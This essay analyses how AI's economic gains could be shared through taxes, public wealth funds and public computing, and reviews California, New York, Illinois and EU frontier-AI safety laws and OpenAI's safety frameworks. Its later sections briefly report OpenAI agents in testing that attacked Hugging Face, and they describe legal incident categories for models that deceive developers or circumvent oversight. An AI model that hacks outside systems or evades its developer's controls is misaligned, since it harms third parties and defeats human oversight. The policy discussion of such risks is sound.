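OpenAI's leaders expect people to gain mainly by using AI. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI with the arrival of electricity in rural American towns in the 1920s, which brought light at night, pumps and refrigeration into ordinary homes. They want to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" that people can use as they choose.

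The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Rivals copied new products and prices fell, so other people received about $44 in value for every dollar an innovator kept. If AI follows the same pattern, a company could do more good by selling a useful product cheaply than by giving away all its profits. People who judge OpenAI only by its foundation's grants overlook what may be the larger part of its contribution.

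The pattern depends on how much AI companies compete. O'Keefe and colleagues explain why a few firms might come to dominate AI. Developing a system is expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, and a company with data from many fields can use what its systems learn in one field to improve their work in another. They also give reasons to doubt that a few firms will dominate, such as methods that need less data. For now, OpenAI and Anthropic compete hard with each other and with Chinese developers whose models are free to download, so high prices are not the immediate worry.

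Work is a more serious concern. In the period Nordhaus studied, people whose jobs disappeared could usually find others, and they used their wages to buy the cheaper goods. O'Keefe and colleagues describe what would change using the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily employers can replace human work with automated work. If it is below 1, the two kinds of work complement each other, so cheap AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable and wages rise. If it is above 1, employers can replace people, and the share of income that goes to wages falls.

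A hypothetical case shows why a low share for the innovator is not enough. A translator's customers pay $50,000 a year for the work, then switch to an AI that does it for $1,000. The customers save $49,000 and the AI company gets $1,000, which is 2% of the total and close to Nordhaus's figure. If the translator finds another job at $45,000, society is $45,000 better off. If AI can also do every other job, the translator loses the full $50,000, which equals the combined gains of the customers and the AI company.

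The translator could still benefit from access to AI, by using it for medical advice or to learn a new skill. But people benefit from cheaper goods mostly in proportion to what they can afford to buy. Whole countries could be in the translator's position. Many countries have industrialised by taking advantage of their low wages, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite evidence that new technologies are already weakening that advantage for poorer countries.

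Altman and Pachocki reject the premise that AI will take over all work. They write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and expect people to go on deciding what is worth doing. That may well happen, and experts disagree about AI's long-run effect on jobs. But OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and people can earn a living by deciding what is worth doing only if someone will pay them for it. A personal AGI could give an unemployed translator excellent financial advice, but it would not pay the rent, and nothing OpenAI or Anthropic has pledged so far comes close to replacing a lost salary.

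## Taxes, public funds and public ownership

A government can share AI's gains even if AI companies have not promised to do so. It can tax profits, wealth or the use of AI, and it can own shares or computers. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for the United States, from a fee on the water that data centres use to public ownership of AI companies. Those who pay a tax to the government often pass its cost on to others.

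| Tool | Who probably pays in the end | How to avoid it | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax on profits | Mostly shareholders, partly staff and customers | Report the profits in a low-tax country | Long experience, including of avoidance |
| Tax on capital gains | Owners who sell at a profit | Keep the shares and borrow against them | Long experience |
| Tax on AI use | Mostly customers, through higher prices | Run a free model on one's own machines | Little, though sales taxes are similar |
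| Tax on chips or data centres | Data centre owners, then AI companies and their customers | Build in another country | Property and electricity taxes |
| Tax paid in shares | Existing shareholders, and new ones if it continues | Move abroad or stay below the size limit | Very little |
| Shares bought with public money | Taxpayers, if the shares do badly | Refuse to sell | Norway, Alaska and recent US stakes |
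| Public computing capacity | Taxpayers | Does not apply | Research computers |

### Why taxes on wages would raise less

Rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) examines what would happen to this revenue if AI took over most work. If wages make up 60% of national income and the average tax on them is 30%, the government collects 18% of national income. If wages shrink to 20% of national income, the same rate brings in only 6%. The government would need a 90% rate to collect 18% again, and few people would work for a tenth of their pay.

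Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on taxing consumption. People who live off AI shares pay no tax on wages, but they would pay a consumption tax whenever they spent their gains. Poor people spend nearly all their income, so this tax alone would take the largest share of income from them. The two economists therefore combine it with an equal payment to everyone. With a 20% tax and a payment of $10,000, someone who buys $20,000 of goods pays $4,000 in tax and comes out $6,000 ahead, while someone who buys $1 million of goods pays $200,000 in tax. The United States would have to build much of the system for collecting the tax because, as Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) points out, it is the only G7 country without a national value-added tax.

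A consumption tax would miss wealth that no human spends. Korinek and Lockwood consider a later stage in which AI systems produce most of the economy's value and use a growing part of it to expand themselves. They compare taxing these systems to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4%. This stage may never come, and *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) leaves it out because only the most extreme forecasts include it.

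### Taxing profits without taxing investment

Economists distinguish a normal return, the minimum that would persuade someone to invest, from a rent, which is anything above that. If an investor needs 8% to build a data centre and earns 30%, the government could tax the extra 22 points heavily and the investor would still build. A tax on the first 8 points would stop some projects.

A cash-flow tax can collect a share of rent, the return above the normal one, while leaving the normal return effectively untaxed. The company deducts the full cost of an investment immediately and pays tax on everything the investment later brings in. Suppose the tax rate is 25%, the normal return is 8%, and a company spends $100 million, which cuts its tax bill by $25 million. If it gets back $108 million a year later, it pays $27 million in tax. Its own $75 million has become $81 million, so it still earns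 8% after tax. If it gets back $130 million instead, it pays $32.5 million, and the extra $5.5 million in tax is a quarter of the $22 million in rent.

Norway has taxed oil companies in much this way since 2022. Its combined tax rate on their profits is 78%, and it refunds the tax value of losses, so the state shares both the cost of dry wells and the income from productive ones. But unlike an oil field, an AI company can move at least some of its business to another country.

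Korinek and Lockwood warn that high profits may also be a reward for risk. An investor who puts $1 million into each of ten AI companies, loses nine of the investments and gets $12 million from the tenth has gained only 20% overall. A government that taxed the profit on the tenth investment without refunding anything for the nine losses would tax far more than rent.

The distinction helps with a current dispute over data centres. US companies can immediately deduct the full cost of much of their equipment. Ramzanali argues that preferential tax policies help to fund the AI boom, while the Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* defends the immediate deduction as neutral treatment that any industry can use. Cato's argument works for investments that shareholders pay for. But the cash-flow tax that Korinek and Lockwood describe allows no deduction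 for interest, whereas US companies can deduct much of theirs. A company that borrows to build a data centre can therefore benefit from both deductions, which together can amount to a subsidy. Limiting the interest deduction for every industry would address this better than ending the immediate deduction for data centres alone.

Like the windfall clause, a tax on profits would collect little from a loss-making company such as Anthropic, so taxing the owners looks more promising. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested higher capital gains taxes for top earners, along with corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei has proposed funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. Both companies' leaders would pay more under these ideas, which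 counts in their favour.

Americans owe capital gains tax only when they sell, and if they keep their shares until they die, their heirs owe nothing on the gains up to then. A founder could hold $20 billion in shares, live well by borrowing against them, and never pay tax on the gains. Anthropic's 2025 collection of ideas includes a partial answer from the tax scholar David Gamage, who would add a low yearly tax on a business's wealth to the tax on its income. It is harder for a company to disguise its income and dispute its valuation at the same time than to do either alone. Gamage would also tax multinational companies where their customers are, which would make it less useful to book profits in a tax haven.

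### Taxes on AI use and on data centres

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. Developers already count tokens to bill customers, so a government could tax token usage. The U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), introduced in the House on August 6, would do this and create a Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. Fortune (2026) describes what appears to be the same bill, with a tax rate that would rise automatically with unemployment and revenue that would go toward creating jobs in construction, child care and elder care. Linking the rate to unemployment would bring in money when people need it, but the rate would also rise in a recession that AI did not cause.

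Korinek and Lockwood support token taxes only on final use by people, not on use by businesses. If a flour mill, a delivery firm and a bakery all paid tax on their AI, the price of bread would include the tax three times. A fixed charge per token would also fall hardest on the cheap access that OpenAI presents as its main way of sharing AI's benefits. A charge of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million, but doubles the price of one that costs $1. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid this.

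Sellers might also avoid a token tax by under-reporting tokens or redefining them, and users can avoid it by running free models on their own machines. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes a three-stage audit to enforce the tax. Audits could catch a large developer that under-reports, but they would do little about millions of people running models on their own computers.

Computing hardware is easier to find, but Korinek and Lockwood would not tax it until the distant stage when AI systems use most resources themselves, because earlier taxes would discourage useful investment. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also distinguishes hardware from AI software because taxing them has different effects. It cites research in which taxing AI instead of ordinary capital can become the best policy once people who do mental work are worse off than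 manual workers.

Anger about data centres has already led members of Congress to propose taxes on them. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) announced Senator Ron Wyden's plans in October. Wyden, who will chair the committee from 2027, has drafted a tax on data centres' gross revenue but has not chosen the rate. Senator Ruben Gallego proposes 10%, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, would tax away the value of any incentive that a state or city gives a data centre, which would leave states and cities no reason to compete by offering incentives.

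A tax on revenue can take a share of profit much higher than the tax rate. A data centre with $100 million in revenue and $20 million in profit would lose half its profit to a 10% revenue tax. Cato calculates that even a low single-digit rate could push total taxes above 100% of profits in some parts of the country. With demand as strong as it is now, data centres would probably recover some of the tax by charging AI companies more, and people who use AI would then pay part of it.

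Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) predicts that Congress will find it easier to remove tax breaks than to pass Wyden's new tax. Senator Mark Warner's plan to remove tax breaks would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years, or less than $9 a year for each US resident. That would hardly help anyone who lost a job to AI. But *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that an AI tax can also pay for oversight. The $3 billion a year from Warner's plan is several times the Federal Trade Commission's budget.

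### What Alaska and Norway do with oil money

A public wealth fund invests money and uses the returns for public spending or payments to citizens. Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its oil royalties and similar income into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests worldwide. The state can draw about 5% of the fund's average value each year, and legislators divide the money between public services and an equal dividend for residents. The fund has over $89 billion and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025, according to a summary of Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. These dividends used at most about a sixth of what the state could draw that year.

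Norway's fund is much larger, at roughly $2 trillion. The government puts in all its net income from oil and gas, which comes from taxes, its own share of the fields and its stake in the producer Equinor. The fund pays no dividend to individuals. Under a rule that Norway's parties broadly accept, the government spends about 3% of the fund a year, roughly its expected return after inflation, through the ordinary budget.

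A 2022 paper by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, who now advises Anthropic on economics, examined whether Alaska's dividend makes people work less. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began in 1982, and found no effect on overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people cut their hours, but that residents also spent the money locally, which created jobs for others.

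Matthew Berman of the University of Alaska Anchorage found in 2018 that the dividend had substantially reduced poverty among rural Indigenous Alaskans. The effect was larger for children and elders, and it had shrunk over time.

These results are encouraging about equal payments, but they are weaker evidence about an economy in which AI does most of the work. When Alaskans spent their dividends, they created jobs because businesses needed people to serve them. If the businesses could use AI instead, the same spending might create few jobs. The dividend is also far too small to live on, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a full income.

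Alaska and Norway also started with oil that the public already owned. AI companies belong to their shareholders, although Sanders argues that the public has a claim because developers trained their models on humanity's collective knowledge. A government that wants a stake in these companies has to buy it, receive it as a gift or take it as a tax.

### A 10% stake in Anthropic and OpenAI

Suppose a US government fund held 10% of Anthropic and 10% of OpenAI. If Anthropic were worth the $1.5 trillion implied by its offer price in November 2026, and OpenAI $852 billion, the fund's stakes would be worth about $235 billion. If the fund paid out 4% a year, it would distribute $9.4 billion, or about $28 to each of 340 million residents. The table assumes that neither company issues new shares and that the fund keeps its full stakes.

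| Growth in the companies' value | Value of the 10% stake | Yearly payment per resident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $235 billion | $28 |
| Tenfold | $2.35 trillion | $277 |
| A hundredfold | $23.5 trillion | $2,767 |

The payments are small because the fund has so many owners. It would hold about $690 per American, while Alaska's fund holds around $120,000 per Alaskan and Norway's about $350,000 per Norwegian. Even if the two companies grew a hundredfold in value, to about twice the world's current annual output, the payment would not cover a few months' rent in many cities. A fund meant to replace wages would need a larger stake or a wider range of companies.

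If competition keeps AI cheap, most of the gains may go to chipmakers or to companies that use AI well. A fund that owned only the two developers would miss those gains, which is another reason to hold a wider range of assets. OpenAI's own proposal is for a fund that would hold assets from across the AI economy, get some of its starting money from AI companies, and send the returns directly to citizens, according to Fortune (2026).

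The government would have to get its stake before anyone knew how valuable it would become. Suppose investors think a company has a one in ten chance of being worth $10 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. They would value it at about $1 trillion today, so 10% of it would cost $100 billion. Once its success was certain, the same 10% would cost $1 trillion, and the government would have missed the gain it wanted to share. It could still impose a tax then, but some of the richest people and companies in history would oppose it.

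A government that buys early at a fair price should not expect a profit. In this example it loses its $100 billion nine times out of ten. The investment pays out only if AI succeeds spectacularly, when the most people are likely to need the money. Korinek and Lockwood therefore describe such funds as insurance and list them among the measures to take in advance.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes responses to three levels of unemployment. At about 5%, it proposes training grants and wage insurance, and at 10%, mainly larger unemployment benefits. It proposes new taxes, a basic income and public wealth funds only if unemployment becomes "unprecedented". This order is sensible for benefits, which a government can increase when people need them, but a public wealth fund that started buying then would probably find shares in the successful companies very expensive. Anthropic's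 one proposal for earlier ownership is to let people hold stakes in AI companies in existing tax-favoured accounts that are now limited to index funds.

### Proposals from 5% to 50%

OpenAI proposed its fund in April 2026 but called its ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In June, Altman and Pachocki wrote that everyone should have the chance of "a meaningful share" in AI's prosperity, without naming a tax or a fund. In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman had floated the idea of every leading AI company giving the US government 5% of its shares, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $43 billion at its March valuation.

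The Fulcrum criticises this plan as a single injection of money that would run out after ten years, and prefers a permanent fund like Norway's. A fund that spent only its returns would not run out, although Norway keeps adding oil money to its fund and nothing would replenish Altman's. The Fulcrum proposes that the government borrow every month and invest the proceeds. Such a fund would gain only if its investments earned more than the interest on the debt. If they earned less, taxpayers would owe the difference.

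A bill that Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026 would make large AI companies hand over 50% of their shares. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) wrongly describes the payment as monthly.

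A $7 trillion fund implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion, about six times the combined value of Anthropic and OpenAI in the example above. Most of the money would therefore come from other companies. The bill covers any business with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Reason lists Nvidia, Tesla and Dell among the companies it would cover. Companies that also do other business would have to separate it from their AI business within 90 days.

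Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if the shares' value halved, the payments would halve too, and anyone who relied on them would lose money.

The Trump administration favours a smaller stake. Vice President JD Vance said the president supports giving Americans a share in AI companies and prefers "pre-distribution" to cash payments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?* reports that Donald Trump said in October that deals with OpenAI and Anthropic were possible but ruled out nationalising them.

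Unions have mostly asked for measures other than those in Sanders's bill. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, centred its AI programme of October 2025 on collective bargaining, transparency and limits on harmful uses. Swedish unions came close to Sanders's proposal in 1976, when they endorsed a plan to make larger companies issue new shares worth 20% of their profits every year to funds that workers would control. The government adopted a much weaker version in 1984, and a later government abolished it in the early 1990s.

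Neither Sanders's bill nor the House's token tax seems close to a vote. Both lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto whatever they pass.

### Whether a share tax would slow investment

A one-off tax on existing shares does little to discourage investment, because people have already invested. But this holds only if investors believe the tax won't be repeated, and under Sanders's bill it would be. Whenever a company issued new shares, even to pay its staff, it would have to give the government half of them, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026).

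Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, the government already owns half of it, and it needs $10 billion for a data centre. The company sells new shares to investors and gives the government the same number for free. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the government's half has risen from $50 billion to $55 billion. The new investors hold $10 billion in shares, which leaves the earlier private owners with $45 billion, $5 billion less than they had before. They would agree to this only if the data centre were worth far more than it cost, so many useful projects would never get built.

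New companies would face a similar problem, since their investors would know that half the company would go to the government once sales reached $200 million. Some companies would stop growing at that point or start in another country. The bill's rules against moving abroad to escape the tax apply only to companies that are already American.

LPE Project defends a tax paid in new shares partly because the government would get its stake without spending taxpayers' money, which is an advantage over buying shares. The government could keep that advantage and avoid most of the damage by taking a smaller stake once and exempting later share sales. A 5% stake taken this way would cost existing owners about as much as a 5% fall in the share price, which often happens within a week.

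### A state that owns what it regulates

If the government earns money from AI companies, it may become reluctant to restrict them. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares this to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". The administration bought its stakes without congressional approval. Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of shares in Nvidia and has considered having the government take a stake in it. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want public shareholders as insurance against regulation.

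The federal government already takes 21% of companies' profits in tax, and few people think this stops officials from regulating. But a dividend from AI shares would be much more visible to voters. If a safety law caused the shares in Sanders's fund to fall by 20%, each American's yearly payment would drop from about $1,030 to about $820, and politicians who voted for the law would have to defend it to every household.

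Sanders intends his bill to have the opposite effect. It would create an Independent Commission for Democratic AI, which would use the government's votes to block harmful decisions. With half the votes, the commission would have far more power over a dangerous release than Anthropic's trustees have. It might also displace the trustees, because the bill takes shares "in exact proportion" to those that exist. If this includes special voting stock, the commission would get half of the shares that let Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation choose directors.

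Norway separates the roles of owner and regulator. Its fund invests only abroad, so Norwegian regulators rarely deal with companies it owns. The fund also limits itself to 10% of the votes in almost any listed company. The United States could not invest only abroad, because the companies whose gains it wants to share are American. It could hold shares without votes, as some of Anthropic's business partners do, and leave safety to an agency with no role in the fund. Voters would still care about their dividend, but a fund that held shares in thousands of companies would lose little when the government restricted one of them.

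### Who controls the fund and when it pays

Intel shows how profitable a public stake can be. In 2025, the US government agreed to provide up to $8.9 billion for about 10% of the chipmaker, and Trump says the investment has since made $60 billion to $70 billion. But this was a single deal that the president arranged personally, and no law gives citizens a share of the gain. Canada has just invested $1.6 billion in the AI developer Cohere, and BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the "poster child" for government investment* reports complaints about the opaque terms. Canada invested to build up a national company, and that goal can conflict with earning the most for the public.

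A law can make it harder for politicians to choose favourites by requiring the fund to invest in a broad range of companies under published rules. Sanders's commission would have more discretion, because it would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and these goals are broad enough to justify many different decisions. The president would nominate its seven members from a list provided by Congress, and no more than four could come from one party.

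Politicians can also redirect the payments. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend to about half of what the usual formula would have given, because falling oil revenue had left the state with a budget deficit. Alaska's Supreme Court upheld the cut the following year. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, so legislators now argue about the dividend's size every year. An AI fund would face the same pressure, particularly if AI had reduced tax revenue from wages.

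Paying out too early would also be a mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI do not pay regular dividends, so the fund in the example could raise its $9.4 billion only by selling shares. If it sold 4% of its remaining shares every year, it would have about 44% of its original shares after 20 years. It would give up more than half of its claim on the later growth that justified the fund, in return for payments that began at $28.

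It would be better for a public fund to reinvest everything at first, with the conditions for starting payments set in law, such as a minimum fund value per resident. Alaska waited six years to pay its first dividend. People who lose their jobs before payments start would need unemployment insurance and help funded by ordinary taxes, which can reach them much faster.

### Publicly owned computers

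A government can also share access to AI by owning the computers that run it. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 advanced chips, cost about £225 million and opened fully in 2025. The US National AI Research Resource pilot has given researchers computing time since 2024, much of it donated by companies. California has created a body to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

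Researchers with access to such machines can test AI systems and develop uses that don't interest a company, such as finding a treatment for a rare disease in poor countries. They can also check a developer's claims without asking it for computing time. A government that mainly wants independent knowledge about AI may do better to spend a billion dollars on these machines than on shares.

The public machines are far smaller than the companies' own. The roughly $70 billion that Anthropic must pay its suppliers within a year is more than 200 times what Isambard-AI cost. Chips also become outdated within several years, so a public cluster needs new money regularly, while a wealth fund can grow without it. Researchers using a public cluster would also need developers to license their best models. Otherwise, they would have to use models that anyone can download, which are some months behind.

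## Laws that limit the risks

A tax or a public fund can spread AI's gains, but neither makes an accident less likely. A founding charter cannot settle how much danger is acceptable, because the people in danger had no part in writing it. Suppose a developer believes its new model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that costs outsiders $1 trillion, an expected loss of $1 billion. If releasing the model early would earn the company $500 million, the company would gain from a release that leaves society worse off, and under a charter the company makes the decision. Even honest managers may underestimate a danger that falls mostly on other people.

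Legislators represent those other people, at least within their own borders. But they know much less than developers about how AI systems fail, so the first American laws on advanced AI prescribe few specific safeguards. Instead, these laws require each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules, and allow a public authority to seek penalties against developers that don't comply.

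### What California, New York, Illinois and the EU require

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Under the law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), these large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of models it uses internally.

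A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law bars developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk or retaliating against safety staff who tell the attorney general about a serious danger. This makes the attorney general more likely to learn that managers overruled a safety team, even if nothing went wrong.

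Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm generally counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that the attack on Hugging Face triggered no disclosure rule. That is probably right, since no injuries were reported and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. California could still try to apply the last part of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That part excludes tests designed to provoke such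 deception, but OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements without a new law.

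New York is hiring or funding people who can understand what companies send it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, that will evaluate AI systems and help review safety frameworks. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

New York's legislators had first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act. The final version cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also dropped outside audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains. Illinois then included audits in its own law, SB 315, in July 2026.

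The European Union's AI Act applies to more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for developers. The developer of such a model must evaluate and secure it, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign. The Code requires a first incident report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cyberattack and 15 days for serious damage to health or property.

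| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Outside checks | Developer describes its own use of them | Developer describes its own use of them | Annual independent audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
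| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for registration | Attorney general | European Commission |

The American penalties are very small for companies of this size. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. One lapse could involve several violations, and a company preparing to sell shares may fear the court case more than the fine. But only the EU's penalty is large enough by itself to change a decision about a major release. For Anthropic, 3% of a year's revenue at the same rate would be about $2 billion.

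### OpenAI's two safety frameworks

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May 2026, OpenAI says it designed the document to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of laws including California's and the EU's. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said it included practices beyond current legal requirements. Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one and lists four main differences.

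| Subject | Preparedness Framework, according to Not For Private Gain | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping development | OpenAI stops developing a model that reaches a critical capability | OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
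| Safety Advisory Group, an internal body | Determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | Makes recommendations that inform the decision |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered "in some cases" |

The difference on internal models is the most serious because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Under SB 53, a framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's framework covers internal models only for that one risk, so the company seems to have read an example in the law as the full requirement. California could argue that the framework does not comply.

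Two of the other differences are smaller than they look. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promises outside testing only if the company decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive or a delegate, rather than the advisory group, makes the final decision under the framework.

The newer text has no clear equivalent of the promise to stop development. OpenAI writes there that a model with acceptable risks "may be approved for continued development", which implies that it might stop work on others. An attorney general would struggle to enforce that implication in court.

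The newer framework covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI removed this risk from the Preparedness Framework's main risk categories in 2025, and it calls its approach to the risk in the newer framework exploratory.

The Preparedness Framework also did not yet specify safeguards for critical capabilities, its highest level of danger. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level, but it had not done so by August 2026, when it announced that Astra, a coming model, might have critical hacking abilities. It slowed some training and promised an update.

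California may still be able to use the Preparedness Framework against OpenAI. SB 53 defines a safety framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, which fairly describes both documents. A lawyer for the state could argue that OpenAI must comply with both, whichever one it names as its official framework. If OpenAI falsely claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework, it could also violate the law's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

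### The reward for promising less

Like the law on deceptive statements, a law that enforces whatever a company writes gives the company a reason to promise less. If one developer promises outside tests for hacking ability, another promises only to consider them, and both skip the tests for a model, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53, but only from the first developer. SB 53 also lets that developer weaken its promise if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of the change.

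Earlier in 2026, critics claimed that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published the less demanding framework a few months later. The timing does not prove that the complaint led to the new framework, which OpenAI also needed for Europe, but a less demanding framework clearly makes it easier for OpenAI to comply with the law.

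Both laws require every large developer's framework to cover all ten subjects. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" them, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, so a vague framework that satisfies California might not satisfy New York.

The EU's Code goes further by setting some of the content. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find suitable evaluators. OpenAI's "may solicit" seems weaker, but for European purposes the Frontier Governance Framework is only the public summary of a fuller document, which may contain a firmer promise.

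### Minimum standards, audits and licences

California's legislature tried to set minimum standards in 2024 with a bill called SB 1047. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to take reasonable precautions, subject to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

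Under a standard of reasonable care, a developer gains nothing by being vague. If a court thought that any careful developer would test for hacking ability, both developers in the example would be at fault. But a company might not learn what counted as reasonable until after an accident. Detailed rules would be clearer, but they could be out of date within a year.

Audits are easier to agree on. According to the California Assembly, legislators dropped them from SB 53 to reduce opposition. Illinois, however, will require one every year from 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor must report each way the developer departed from the law and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

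The Illinois audits will check whether companies comply with their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). An auditor could therefore approve a developer that promised only to consider outside tests and did consider them. Financial audits are more useful because companies do not write their own accounting rules. Even so, an annual audit would give the public independent evidence, whereas most of what it gets now comes from the companies.

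California has passed laws regulating AI auditors. From 2029 they must register with the state, and they may not audit their own earlier work or a company in which they have a financial interest that could affect their judgement, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Audits are voluntary, but a company that has one may face less liability if its AI causes harm. Nine days after signing these laws in September 2026, Newsom ordered the state to implement them faster and raised the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside AI companies.

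A licensing requirement would be stricter still, because a developer would need the state's approval before going ahead. Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in 2023. New York's law is a little like licensing, because it bars large developers from operating a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

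Under a real licensing system, officials would have to judge quickly whether a model was safe, mostly from evidence the applicant supplied. They would also need to license training and testing, because a licence for releases alone would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

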